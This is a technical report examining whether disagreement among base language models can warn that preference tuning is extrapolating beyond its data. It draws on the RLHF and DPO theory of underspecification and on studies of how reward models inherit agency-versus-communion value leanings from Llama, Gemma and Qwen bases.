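# Disagreement among base models as a warning that preference tuning is extrapolating

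## What does preference tuning learn, and when is it extrapolating?

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce more of the kinds of responses that people, or other models standing in for them, preferred when comparing pairs. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Comparisons are expensive to collect and cover only a small part of what users later ask, so a tuned model regularly receives prompts unlike any in the comparisons. Its behaviour on those prompts probably comes from pretraining. One proposal for finding them is to give the same prompt to several pretrained models, before any tuning, and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

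### Base models and preference pairs

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned on instructions or preferences. It continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts, the kind of text that surrounds such a sentence on the web. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference tuning and other later training, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

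Much of that change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning usually follows, and each of its training examples has a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the judge preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is from someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One response tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Some labelling interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which response was preferred.

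The standard way to turn such labels into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 gives about 88%, and 3 gives about 95%. To learn the scores, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The result is a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous questions, the labeller's expertise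 and disagreement about values.

The data can't determine the absolute level of the scores, because only differences enter the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is harmless, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best tuned model. But score differences between responses to a prompt unlike any in the data do affect the tuned model, and no label constrains them directly.

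### The tuned model as a reweighted base model

Chasing reward without restraint would ruin the model. The optimum would be to produce the highest-scoring response every time, and the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement anyway. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise over π: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the tuned model π puts more probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The reference model π₀ can be the base model, but it is more often the base model after supervised fine-tuning.

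This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Written out, the quantity to maximise is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))). The expression under π does not sum to one across responses, so one divides it by its own total, Z(x). What remains is the KL divergence between π and that normalised distribution, plus a term that π cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so

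π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tuned model's probability for a response is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior.

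Suppose that one base model answers a prompt with "apologise first" 80% of the time and "give it time" 20% of the time, while another has the proportions reversed. If the reward model scores both answers equally, tuning leaves these proportions unchanged. But the exponential in the formula magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a reward difference of only 0.14 cancels odds of four to one, and under Bradley–Terry that difference corresponds to a preference of about 53.5%. A small difference in reward, even an accidental one, can therefore override the base model's prior. Reward models don't reliably give answers equal scores on unfamiliar prompts. A reward model is also built from a language model, and its scores on such prompts depend partly on its own pretraining.

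Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the solution to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its starting probability, plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs. DPO thus aims at the same target without a separate reward model.

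### Prompts that the data leave open

A preference dataset might contain only cooking questions, with labellers reliably choosing the brisk, definite answer. A user then asks whether to intervene between their mother and sister, who are not speaking after a quarrel. One tuned model gives three firm instructions. Another, which predicts the cooking labels just as well, responds with a question about the quarrel. The labels are compatible with both models because they don't show whether brisk answers are better in general or only for cooking questions.

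The funeral question is therefore an underdetermined prompt, meaning that models that fit the preference data equally well can still behave differently on it. Behaviour on such a prompt is extrapolation because it comes from the model's prior tendencies rather than the preference data, even when tuning has visibly changed the tone.

Extrapolation can go well. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO can find the best responses even when the dataset doesn't cover them and contains only inferior ones, provided that the model generalises in the right direction. Extrapolation can also go badly, even on a familiar prompt. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, the rejected one faster, and reports the suspicion that the freed probability goes to responses no labeller saw. For reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*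 (2026) found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels could look successful on their own dataset but fail on others. Penalising drift from the pretrained model's internal representations improved transfer, which suggests that the pretrained model's tendencies sometimes generalise better than what it learns from the labels.

A prompt like the one about the funeral involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the answers or labels, and more data would not remove it. Sensible people disagree about family quarrels and much else, and Korbak and colleagues cite rates of agreement between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known preference-tuning projects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about what the labellers would have preferred, and more data could reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on how the situation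 is modelled. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a coin toss counts as aleatoric until someone measures the coin's motion.

The common tool for telling aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same job that differ in their random seed, data or pretraining. If two members each split evenly between two answers, their average is also an even split, and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The average is the same if each member is certain of a different answer, but the uncertainty then counts as epistemic. Ensembles of reward models apply this idea to preference scores.

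More data may not help if it comes from the wrong kind of prompt. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two locations and a hidden fair coin. All training examples come from the first location, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At the second location, the label is the coin's result. No number of examples from the first location reduces the uncertainty about the second, which stays at one bit, but a single observation from the second removes it. Another hundred thousand cooking comparisons might do as little for the funeral question. Rare coverage hardly helps either. If one comparison in 100,000 concerned family disputes, then by Young's bound a dataset of 10,000 would leave at least a quarter of the original uncertainty. Real cooking labels presumably carry some information about what people value in advice, so the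 actual problem should be less severe than in Young's example.

Young also proves that in some training regimes the disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty stays high, and that in others the disagreement only reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Disagreement therefore can't be treated as a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proofs do not cover base models that different developers pretrained on different text.

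### What happens outside the tuning domain

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with five preference methods, along with plain supervised fine-tuning. Each experiment used human preferences from a source domain and tested the model in both that domain and a target domain. The shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence. For summaries and answers to questions, another language model judged whether the output beat a human-written reference. On the question-answering task, that judge agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

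The largest losses were in summarisation, where Llama's results were measured as the percentage of outputs that beat the reference. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples new responses during training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
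| Supervised fine-tuning on source data | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| DPO on source preferences | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| GRPO on source preferences | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| DPO on synthetic target preferences | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 |

Karouzos and colleagues read the gap of almost 32 points between Reddit posts and news as over-specialisation by DPO. But the base model already had a gap of 29 points, and DPO raised the score by about 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so most of the improvement carried over. GRPO's gap is much smaller only because it scores lower on Reddit; the two methods are level on news. OLMo gives clearer evidence of harm from tuning. Its base gap was under 3 points, but after supervised fine-tuning on news followed by DPO on Reddit preferences, it scored 91.00 on Reddit with a gap of 30.60.

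The two base models also differed before any tuning. They scored within about 3 points of each other on Reddit posts, but on news OLMo beat the reference 39.14% of the time and Llama 15.96%. This difference is suggestive, and a comparison confined to the source domain would have missed it. However, these scores measure quality, not how different the two models' responses were.

Data from the target domain helped most. The researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write answers to target prompts, and treated each answer as preferred over the original human text. DPO on these pairs scored 78.50 on news, against 62.88 when the same model wrote answers for the source domain. A tenth of the target pairs still gave 77.08, so the source of the data mattered more than the amount, much as Young's argument would lead one to expect. But the outputs were less varied. A measure of semantic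 diversity fell to 0.07, from 0.24 under DPO on source preferences, and about a tenth of the summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses".

Average scores can hide extrapolation. They appeared to fall very little when models tuned on engineering preferences were tested on cooking questions. Yet when a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the engineering-tuned Llama model explained at length how they stop juices from smoking and catching fire, while the untuned model had mentioned flavouring the gravy. The general judge gave the engineering-tuned model a win rate of 61.45% on cooking questions, but a judge instructed to expect a cook's answer gave it 57.62%. The safety results are harder to interpret because the tuning had largely failed even in its training domain. With a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons, GRPO produced safe responses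 only 43.90% of the time on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence. All of these results come from small models working in English, with one direction of transfer per task.

A developer would like to identify such prompts before tuning, without collecting labels in every domain. This report examines the claim that when several base models give clearly different distributions of responses to a prompt, their disagreement reliably shows that the preference data do not determine how a tuned model will behave on it. The second part of the claim is that averaging or stacking the models exposes this uncertainty better than relying on one. For the claim to hold, base models must differ where preference data are missing, and the difference must remain after tuning.

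## Why might disagreement between base models show what the preference data leave open?

When the training data leave a question open, a fine-tuned model's answer often comes from the base model it started from. If different base models favor different responses to a prompt, and the preference data do nothing to bring them closer, the tuned models should favor different responses too. Two small calculations show how far this reasoning holds.

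### Models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models can fail in different ways outside that domain, and a new random seed can be enough to change how a model fails. Misleading data, a better-known problem, can instead lead models to fail in the same way. In one set of skin-lesion images, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a model learned to rely on the ink. A second model trained on those images would presumably learn the same thing, and both would make the same mistakes in a clinic that doesn't use ink.

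The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model that forecasts epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not b or D separately. If infections grow by 0.2 per day, b = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the early counts, but so do b = 1.2 and D = 1. About 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

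They found something similar in real data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated variants. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on a non-British group, and the rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to preference data, using reward models that had similar test accuracy but diverged on other responses. Reward models can diverge even when they share a base. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models that started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons still gave substantially different scores. Using different bases adds a difference that a developer can see before tuning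 begins.

### What the data fix and what they leave alone

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, shows how a starting point fills in what the data omit. Let the reward depend on only two features of a response, its helpfulness h and its flattery f:

r = w_h · h + w_f · f

Labellers compare pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness but contain equal amounts of flattery. To keep the arithmetic simple, they report how much better one response is, and each extra unit of helpfulness is worth 2. Training minimises the squared error between the reported margin m and the predicted one, summed over all pairs:

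L = Σ (m − w_h · Δh − w_f · Δf)²

Because Δf is zero in every pair, changing w_f doesn't affect the error, so gradient descent leaves w_f at its initial value. The helpfulness weight moves to 2 whatever its initial value.

| Base | Starting weights (helpfulness, flattery) | Weights after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (1.5, −1) | (2, −1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

On one prompt, the two candidate responses differ by one unit of helpfulness and are equally flattering. The base models start with margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which means, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that they prefer the more helpful response 62%, 82% and 73% of the time. After fitting, all three have a margin of 2, or 88%, so their earlier disagreement wrongly suggested that the preference data left this comparison open.

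On another prompt, the two responses are equally helpful, but one flatters the user. A prefers the flattering response 73% of the time and B 27%, and fitting to the preference labels changes neither figure. The disagreement between A and B is a correct warning here, because none of the labels provide evidence about flattery.

A developer who had only A and C would get no warning about that prompt. Both favour flattery by the same margin before and after fitting, so their agreement doesn't come from the data. More labels about helpfulness would not reveal that the data leave this prompt open.

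Most real prompts presumably mix the two features. If one response is one unit more helpful and the other is one unit more flattering, A prefers the flattering response before fitting and B prefers the helpful one. After fitting, both prefer the helpful response, A by a margin of 1 and B by 3, so the data determine which response wins but not by how much. If the flattery difference were three units instead, A would still prefer the flattering response after fitting, and B the helpful one.

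The same pattern holds for any linear model with more weights than the data can determine, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains. Gradient descent on squared error ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, plus the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain. For A, that is (2, 0) plus (0, 1). Language models are not linear. The rule still holds approximately for very wide networks, but those results concern training from random weights, which is rather different from starting with a pretrained model.

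In a model with one more layer, training can create disagreement on an open prompt as well as preserve it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model that turns its input into features and then applies a second set of weights, the head. Training still changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data, but it also changes the head, which acts on every feature. If each base in the example has a head that starts at 1 and multiplies both weights, fitting the helpfulness labels by small steps raises the head too. A's effective flattery weight goes from 1 to 1.55, C's from 1 to 1.41, and B's from −1 to −1.21. A and B end up further apart, and A and C, which had agreed exactly, now differ slightly.

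Weight decay, which is often added to training and pulls every weight towards zero, has the opposite effect. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that in linear regression even a small pull towards zero eventually brings gradient descent close to the smallest weights that fit, wherever it began. All three bases would end near (2, 0), giving flattery almost no weight, even though no labeller said it should have none. This can be slow. With decay of strength λ over a training time t, the flattery weight shrinks to e^(−λt) of its starting value, so a run with λt = 0.1 leaves about 90% of it. Unlike weight decay, the KL penalty in preference tuning pulls towards the starting model.

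Keeping each model close to its starting point can even make disagreement informative. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give each member of an ensemble its own random prior. The members come to agree where there are data, and elsewhere their predictions depend on their priors and on how each network generalises. Osband et al. prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, training each member to fit the data while staying close to its prior gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The proof requires random draws from the prior and some extra noise in each member's labels.

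In the flattery example, suppose the pull towards the starting weights counts as much as one labelled pair whose responses differ by one unit in helpfulness. After nine such pairs, A and B have helpfulness weights of 1.85 and 1.95, so their helpfulness gap has fallen from 1 to 0.1, while their flattery gap is still 2. The disagreement that remains after fitting therefore reflects how much evidence the data contain about each feature.

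### Adding the same reward to two bases

The linear example describes a reward model, whose scores have to match the labels. A language model tuned against a reward is different because tuning adds the reward to what the base already prefers. In the formula for the tuned optimum, the normalising total Z(x) cancels when comparing two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as a sum of logarithms:

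tuned log-odds = base log-odds + reward margin / β

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. They are zero when the responses are equally likely and positive when the first is likelier. If two bases, P and Q, receive the same reward, subtracting Q's equation from P's removes the reward altogether:

tuned log-odds of P − tuned log-odds of Q = base log-odds of P − base log-odds of Q

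The gap in log-odds between these two tuned models is the same whether a million comparisons shaped the reward or none did, so we can't learn anything about the preference data from it. But users see the effect of probabilities, which do depend on the reward margin. In the table below, there are only two possible responses, and P starts with log-odds of +1 for the first and Q with −2.

| Reward margin / β | P's probability of the first response | Q's probability of the first response | Difference |
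|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

A large reward margin makes P and Q nearly agree, though a small one can slightly widen the difference between them. They favour opposite responses whenever the margin divided by β lies between −1 and 2. At β = 0.1, this means labellers prefer the first response between 47.5% and 55% of the time. If the reward accurately captures labellers' preferences, a modest preference outside that range is enough to make both models favour the same response.

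The formula also works in reverse. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) treats one model as a tuned version of another and calculates the reward that would produce the first from the second. At β = 0.1, a reward margin of only 0.3 turns Q's odds into P's.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two good responses, one more likely at the start and the other better rewarded. The formula predicted that the tuned model would switch to the better-rewarded response when β fell below about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They say that β values as low as 0.001 are common. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times more likely than another that started equally likely, which would far outweigh any plausible difference between bases. But when two responses have exactly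 equal rewards, tuning preserves the base's odds between them at every value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics training, where every correct answer gets the same reward.

The warning can mislead in two ways. It can miss a gap in the data, because a large margin need not come from data. On an unfamiliar prompt, an accidental margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1 would make both P and Q choose the first response at least 95% of the time, so they would agree even though the preference data hadn't settled the choice. The warning can also appear where data are plentiful, because a small margin can come from an even split. If thousands of labellers divide equally, the fitted margin is about zero, and P and Q keep their original rates of 73% and 12%. Their behaviour still depends on the choice of base, but asking more people would not change that. Disagreement alone therefore can't distinguish a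 question the labellers were never asked from one on which they disagreed.

Real tuning also departs from the formula. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that the objective has a unique optimum but notes that many practical algorithms only approximate that objective. P and Q also don't usually receive the same reward. Under Rafailov and colleagues' DPO, each tuned model defines its own implicit reward. The labels constrain that reward on the training pairs, so P and Q should gain similar amounts there. On other prompts they may gain different amounts, and the gap between them can grow or shrink.

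### Four possible cases

Whether the bases agree on a prompt and whether the data settle it are separate facts, which gives four combinations.

| | The data settle the prompt | The data leave the prompt open |
|---|---|---|
| **Bases disagree** | False alarm: A and B value helpfulness differently, but the labels bring them together | True alarm: A and B differ over flattery, and no label corrects either |
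| **Bases agree** | Rightly no alarm: two bases start with the same helpfulness weight, and the labels fix it at 2 | Miss: A and C both favour flattery, with no data to support it |

The value of the warning depends on how often base models disagree on open and settled prompts, and on how common open prompts are. Suppose base models disagree on 80% of open prompts and 30% of settled ones. If half of all prompts are open, 73% of disagreements occur on open prompts. If only a tenth are open, the figure drops to 23%.

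Base models have to differ in whatever the preference data leave undecided if their disagreement is to reveal most of the prompts that the data leave open. Osband and colleagues could arrange this by drawing their priors at random. Nobody chose the available base models that way, and many learned from similar web text. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors.

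There will be false alarms unless the base models also mostly agree where the preference data are decisive. Neither calculation gives a reason to expect this. In the linear example, the differences over helpfulness are as arbitrary as those over flattery. Pretraining text and labellers may both reflect common opinion, so that base models agree on the questions that have clear labels. That seems plausible for many everyday prompts, but disagreement would then be a sign of contested questions more than of missing data.

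The difference must then affect the tuned model's behaviour. Strong weight decay, a very small β or a large accidental reward margin could each hide it, and supervised fine-tuning on the same examples might make the base models more alike before preference tuning starts. Christian and colleagues find, however, that differences between base models persist in reward models trained on identical data.

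### Measuring before or after tuning

Comparing tuned models is a fairly direct test of whether a prompt is underdetermined. D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times with small changes, such as a new random seed, and confirm that the versions perform almost equally on held-out data. They then compare the versions on tests outside the training domain and look for variation between them, since a uniform decline would point to a different problem.

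Comparing untuned base models skips the check that they fit the data. More seriously, the result cannot depend on the preference data, because the bases existed before anyone used the data. If labellers added comparisons about flattery to the linear example, the data would settle the flattery prompt, but the difference between A and B before tuning would still be 2, as it would for any dataset. Base disagreement can therefore point to a gap in the data only if such gaps tend to fall where bases disagree, or if the developer combines it with a measure of how close a prompt is to the labelled ones.

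Statisticians have a similar question about how much a conclusion depends on the prior. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, strengthen or weaken the prior by raising it to a power and check whether the posterior changes. One of their examples has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and data that give an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is about 4.3. Squaring the prior lowers it to 3.8, and taking the square root raises it to 4.6. Comparing the priors alone would not reveal this sensitivity, because with enough data all three posteriors could be nearly the same even though the priors differ.

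A developer could apply this test to a single base by halving or doubling its log-odds. For Q, with a reward margin of 0.5β, the probability of the first response would be 38% with the log-odds halved and 3% with them doubled. Replacing Q with P gives 82%. There is good reason to use several bases, because a second base can favor the other response, while scaling a single base never reverses its preference. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn that a lack of sensitivity doesn't prove a model sound, and the same caution applies when all the bases agree.

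Measuring disagreement after tuning requires training many models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which meant 25 reward models for every task and size. Measuring disagreement between base models requires only responses from existing models. A developer can do it before any labelling begins and send the prompts with the most disagreement to labellers first. A false alarm then adds only a few unnecessary comparisons, though a miss still leaves a gap in the data.

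A possible compromise is to freeze each base and train only a small reward head on the preference data. This takes much less compute than full tuning and, unlike base disagreement, depends on the labels. In the linear example, it would remove the false alarm about helpfulness. But a fully tuned model may generalise differently. Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on image recognition under ten shifts in the data. Training every layer gave higher average accuracy than training the head alone in the training domain (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy outside it (59% against 66%).

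## Do differences between base models survive preference tuning?

Two base models that disagree about a prompt may still behave alike after learning from the same preferences. The most detailed evidence on this comes from reward models. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the vocabulary.

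### Ten reward models and 54 questions

Their 2026 study tests whether this pattern is systematic in ten reward models from the upper part of a public leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, by varying the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a one-word reply. Scoring each reply takes a separate pass through the reward model, so for these prompts they scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. They searched the full vocabulary only in other parts of the study.

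The first dictionary, with 263 words in this test, covers two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). When the question was about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, whereas a reward model that simply scored certain words highly would have done so for both questions.

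The group averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If scores in both groups followed a normal distribution, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a great deal. Both families also favour communion over agency, which includes freedom and opportunity, but Llama reward models do so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama reward models had 3.67 and 2.33.

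Results from the second dictionary, which sorts 2,040 words by moral theme, are less clear. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher both times, so the difference seems to reflect familiarity with the vocabulary more than a judgement about what is good.

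Comparing finished reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model either. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, and the developers didn't all use the same data or training method.

### The same split before reward training

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be visible in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency nouns higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and purely pretrained versions, so later tuning by Meta and Google can't be its only source.

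They also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between two language models. The obvious measure is the difference in log probability, which acts like a reward that turns one model into the other, as the log-odds formula implies. In practice, this measure ranks junk tokens highest. Suppose one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million. The log ratio is 9.2, though both models would almost never produce the symbol. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 45%, a difference any user would notice, the log ratio is only 2.2.

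Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under the first model and q for the probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.55 and the stray symbol about 0.00000005. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the "best thing" questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared the copy with the original. The MWLR ranked those ten words as the top ten. Weighting by q alone did equally well, but the MWLR has the advantage that swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

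With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, both instruction-tuned, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Larger models from these families are therefore no more alike on this question.

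Single tokens can mislead, though. Fragments such as "Cur" and "Har" also scored well on the Llama side, and "Har" is presumably the start of "Harmony", a communion word. The MWLR also doesn't measure overall disagreement on a prompt, because its positive and negative scores can cancel. For the two models that split 80–20 and 20–80 between "apologise first" and "give it time", the answers score 0.69 and −0.69, which add up to zero. Anyone using the MWLR to flag prompts would have to ignore the signs of the scores.

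### Training both on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, so that only the starting model differed. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of Unified Feedback with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. Each run went through its data twice, and they saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps to see how the ranking of the full vocabulary changed.

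In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578 steps. During training, the Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama reward model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered them for "accuracy". Training on the comparisons brought the two models closer together, but stopped having much effect while a clear difference remained. By step 4,000, about 87% of token pairs in the Llama model and about 92% in the Gemma model were already in their final order.

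More data reduced the final gap. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and which dataset the pairs came from mattered little. However, reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Their gap with Llama did not narrow at all in the Skywork run and remained after the largest run of 106,000 pairs.

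Christian and colleagues also plotted Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a striking gap between them. This doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to close it, because the other group's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text while it learns the preferences, and may well preserve its leanings too. Three models from this series were also among the original ten, so the result is not entirely independent.

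### What the amount of data does and doesn't explain

Disagreement between base models doesn't depend on how much preference data a developer collects, but its accuracy as a warning can. In these runs, the disagreement between Llama and Gemma correctly indicates that reward models tuned on 13,000 comparisons will differ, but with 106,000 comparisons it is close to a false alarm. Disagreement between Llama and Qwen would be a correct warning with either amount of data.

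Value questions appear settled at around 100,000 preference pairs, but the amount of data may not be the reason, because the runs with more pairs also made more updates and so moved the models further. Each run went through its data twice in batches of 16, which meant about 1,600 updates in the smallest run and about 13,000 in the largest. The plateau in the Skywork run is some evidence against the number of updates being the explanation, since thousands of extra updates on the same pairs did little to close the gap. I expect the content of the pairs to matter more than the number of pairs or updates. A few hundred comparisons between self-reliant and family-minded answers might do what 77,000 general ones did not.

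The learning curves also come from one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about which few labellers would insist on a right answer. One would expect a base model's leanings to last longest on such questions, so the curves are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens on requests for code or medical advice. The earlier 2025 study also searched for high-scoring replies of two and nine tokens and found the same qualitative pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on single words. But three model families are too few to support a general rule about how much data closes a gap.

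### Longer answers and other tasks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on full responses. It collected one response from each of eight language models to each of 977 prompts, and had reward models rank the eight. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did, and those built on Llama and Tülu showed the same preference for Llama's and Tülu's responses. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models with the same training data. Differences in the quality of the responses can't explain it, because the reward models were all judging the same responses.

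Reward models also inherit differences from tuning after pretraining. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, yet their reward models tend to favour different responses. Differences in Christian and colleagues' controlled runs may therefore partly reflect earlier tuning, because those runs started from instruction-tuned models that Meta and Google had already trained in their own ways.

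Malik and colleagues provide a comparison without that complication. They trained reward models from two purely pretrained models, as well as from the instruction-tuned versions, on a combined set of about 350,000 preference pairs. The table gives their scores on six kinds of test, using the best training settings found for each starting model.

| Starting model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
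|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 |

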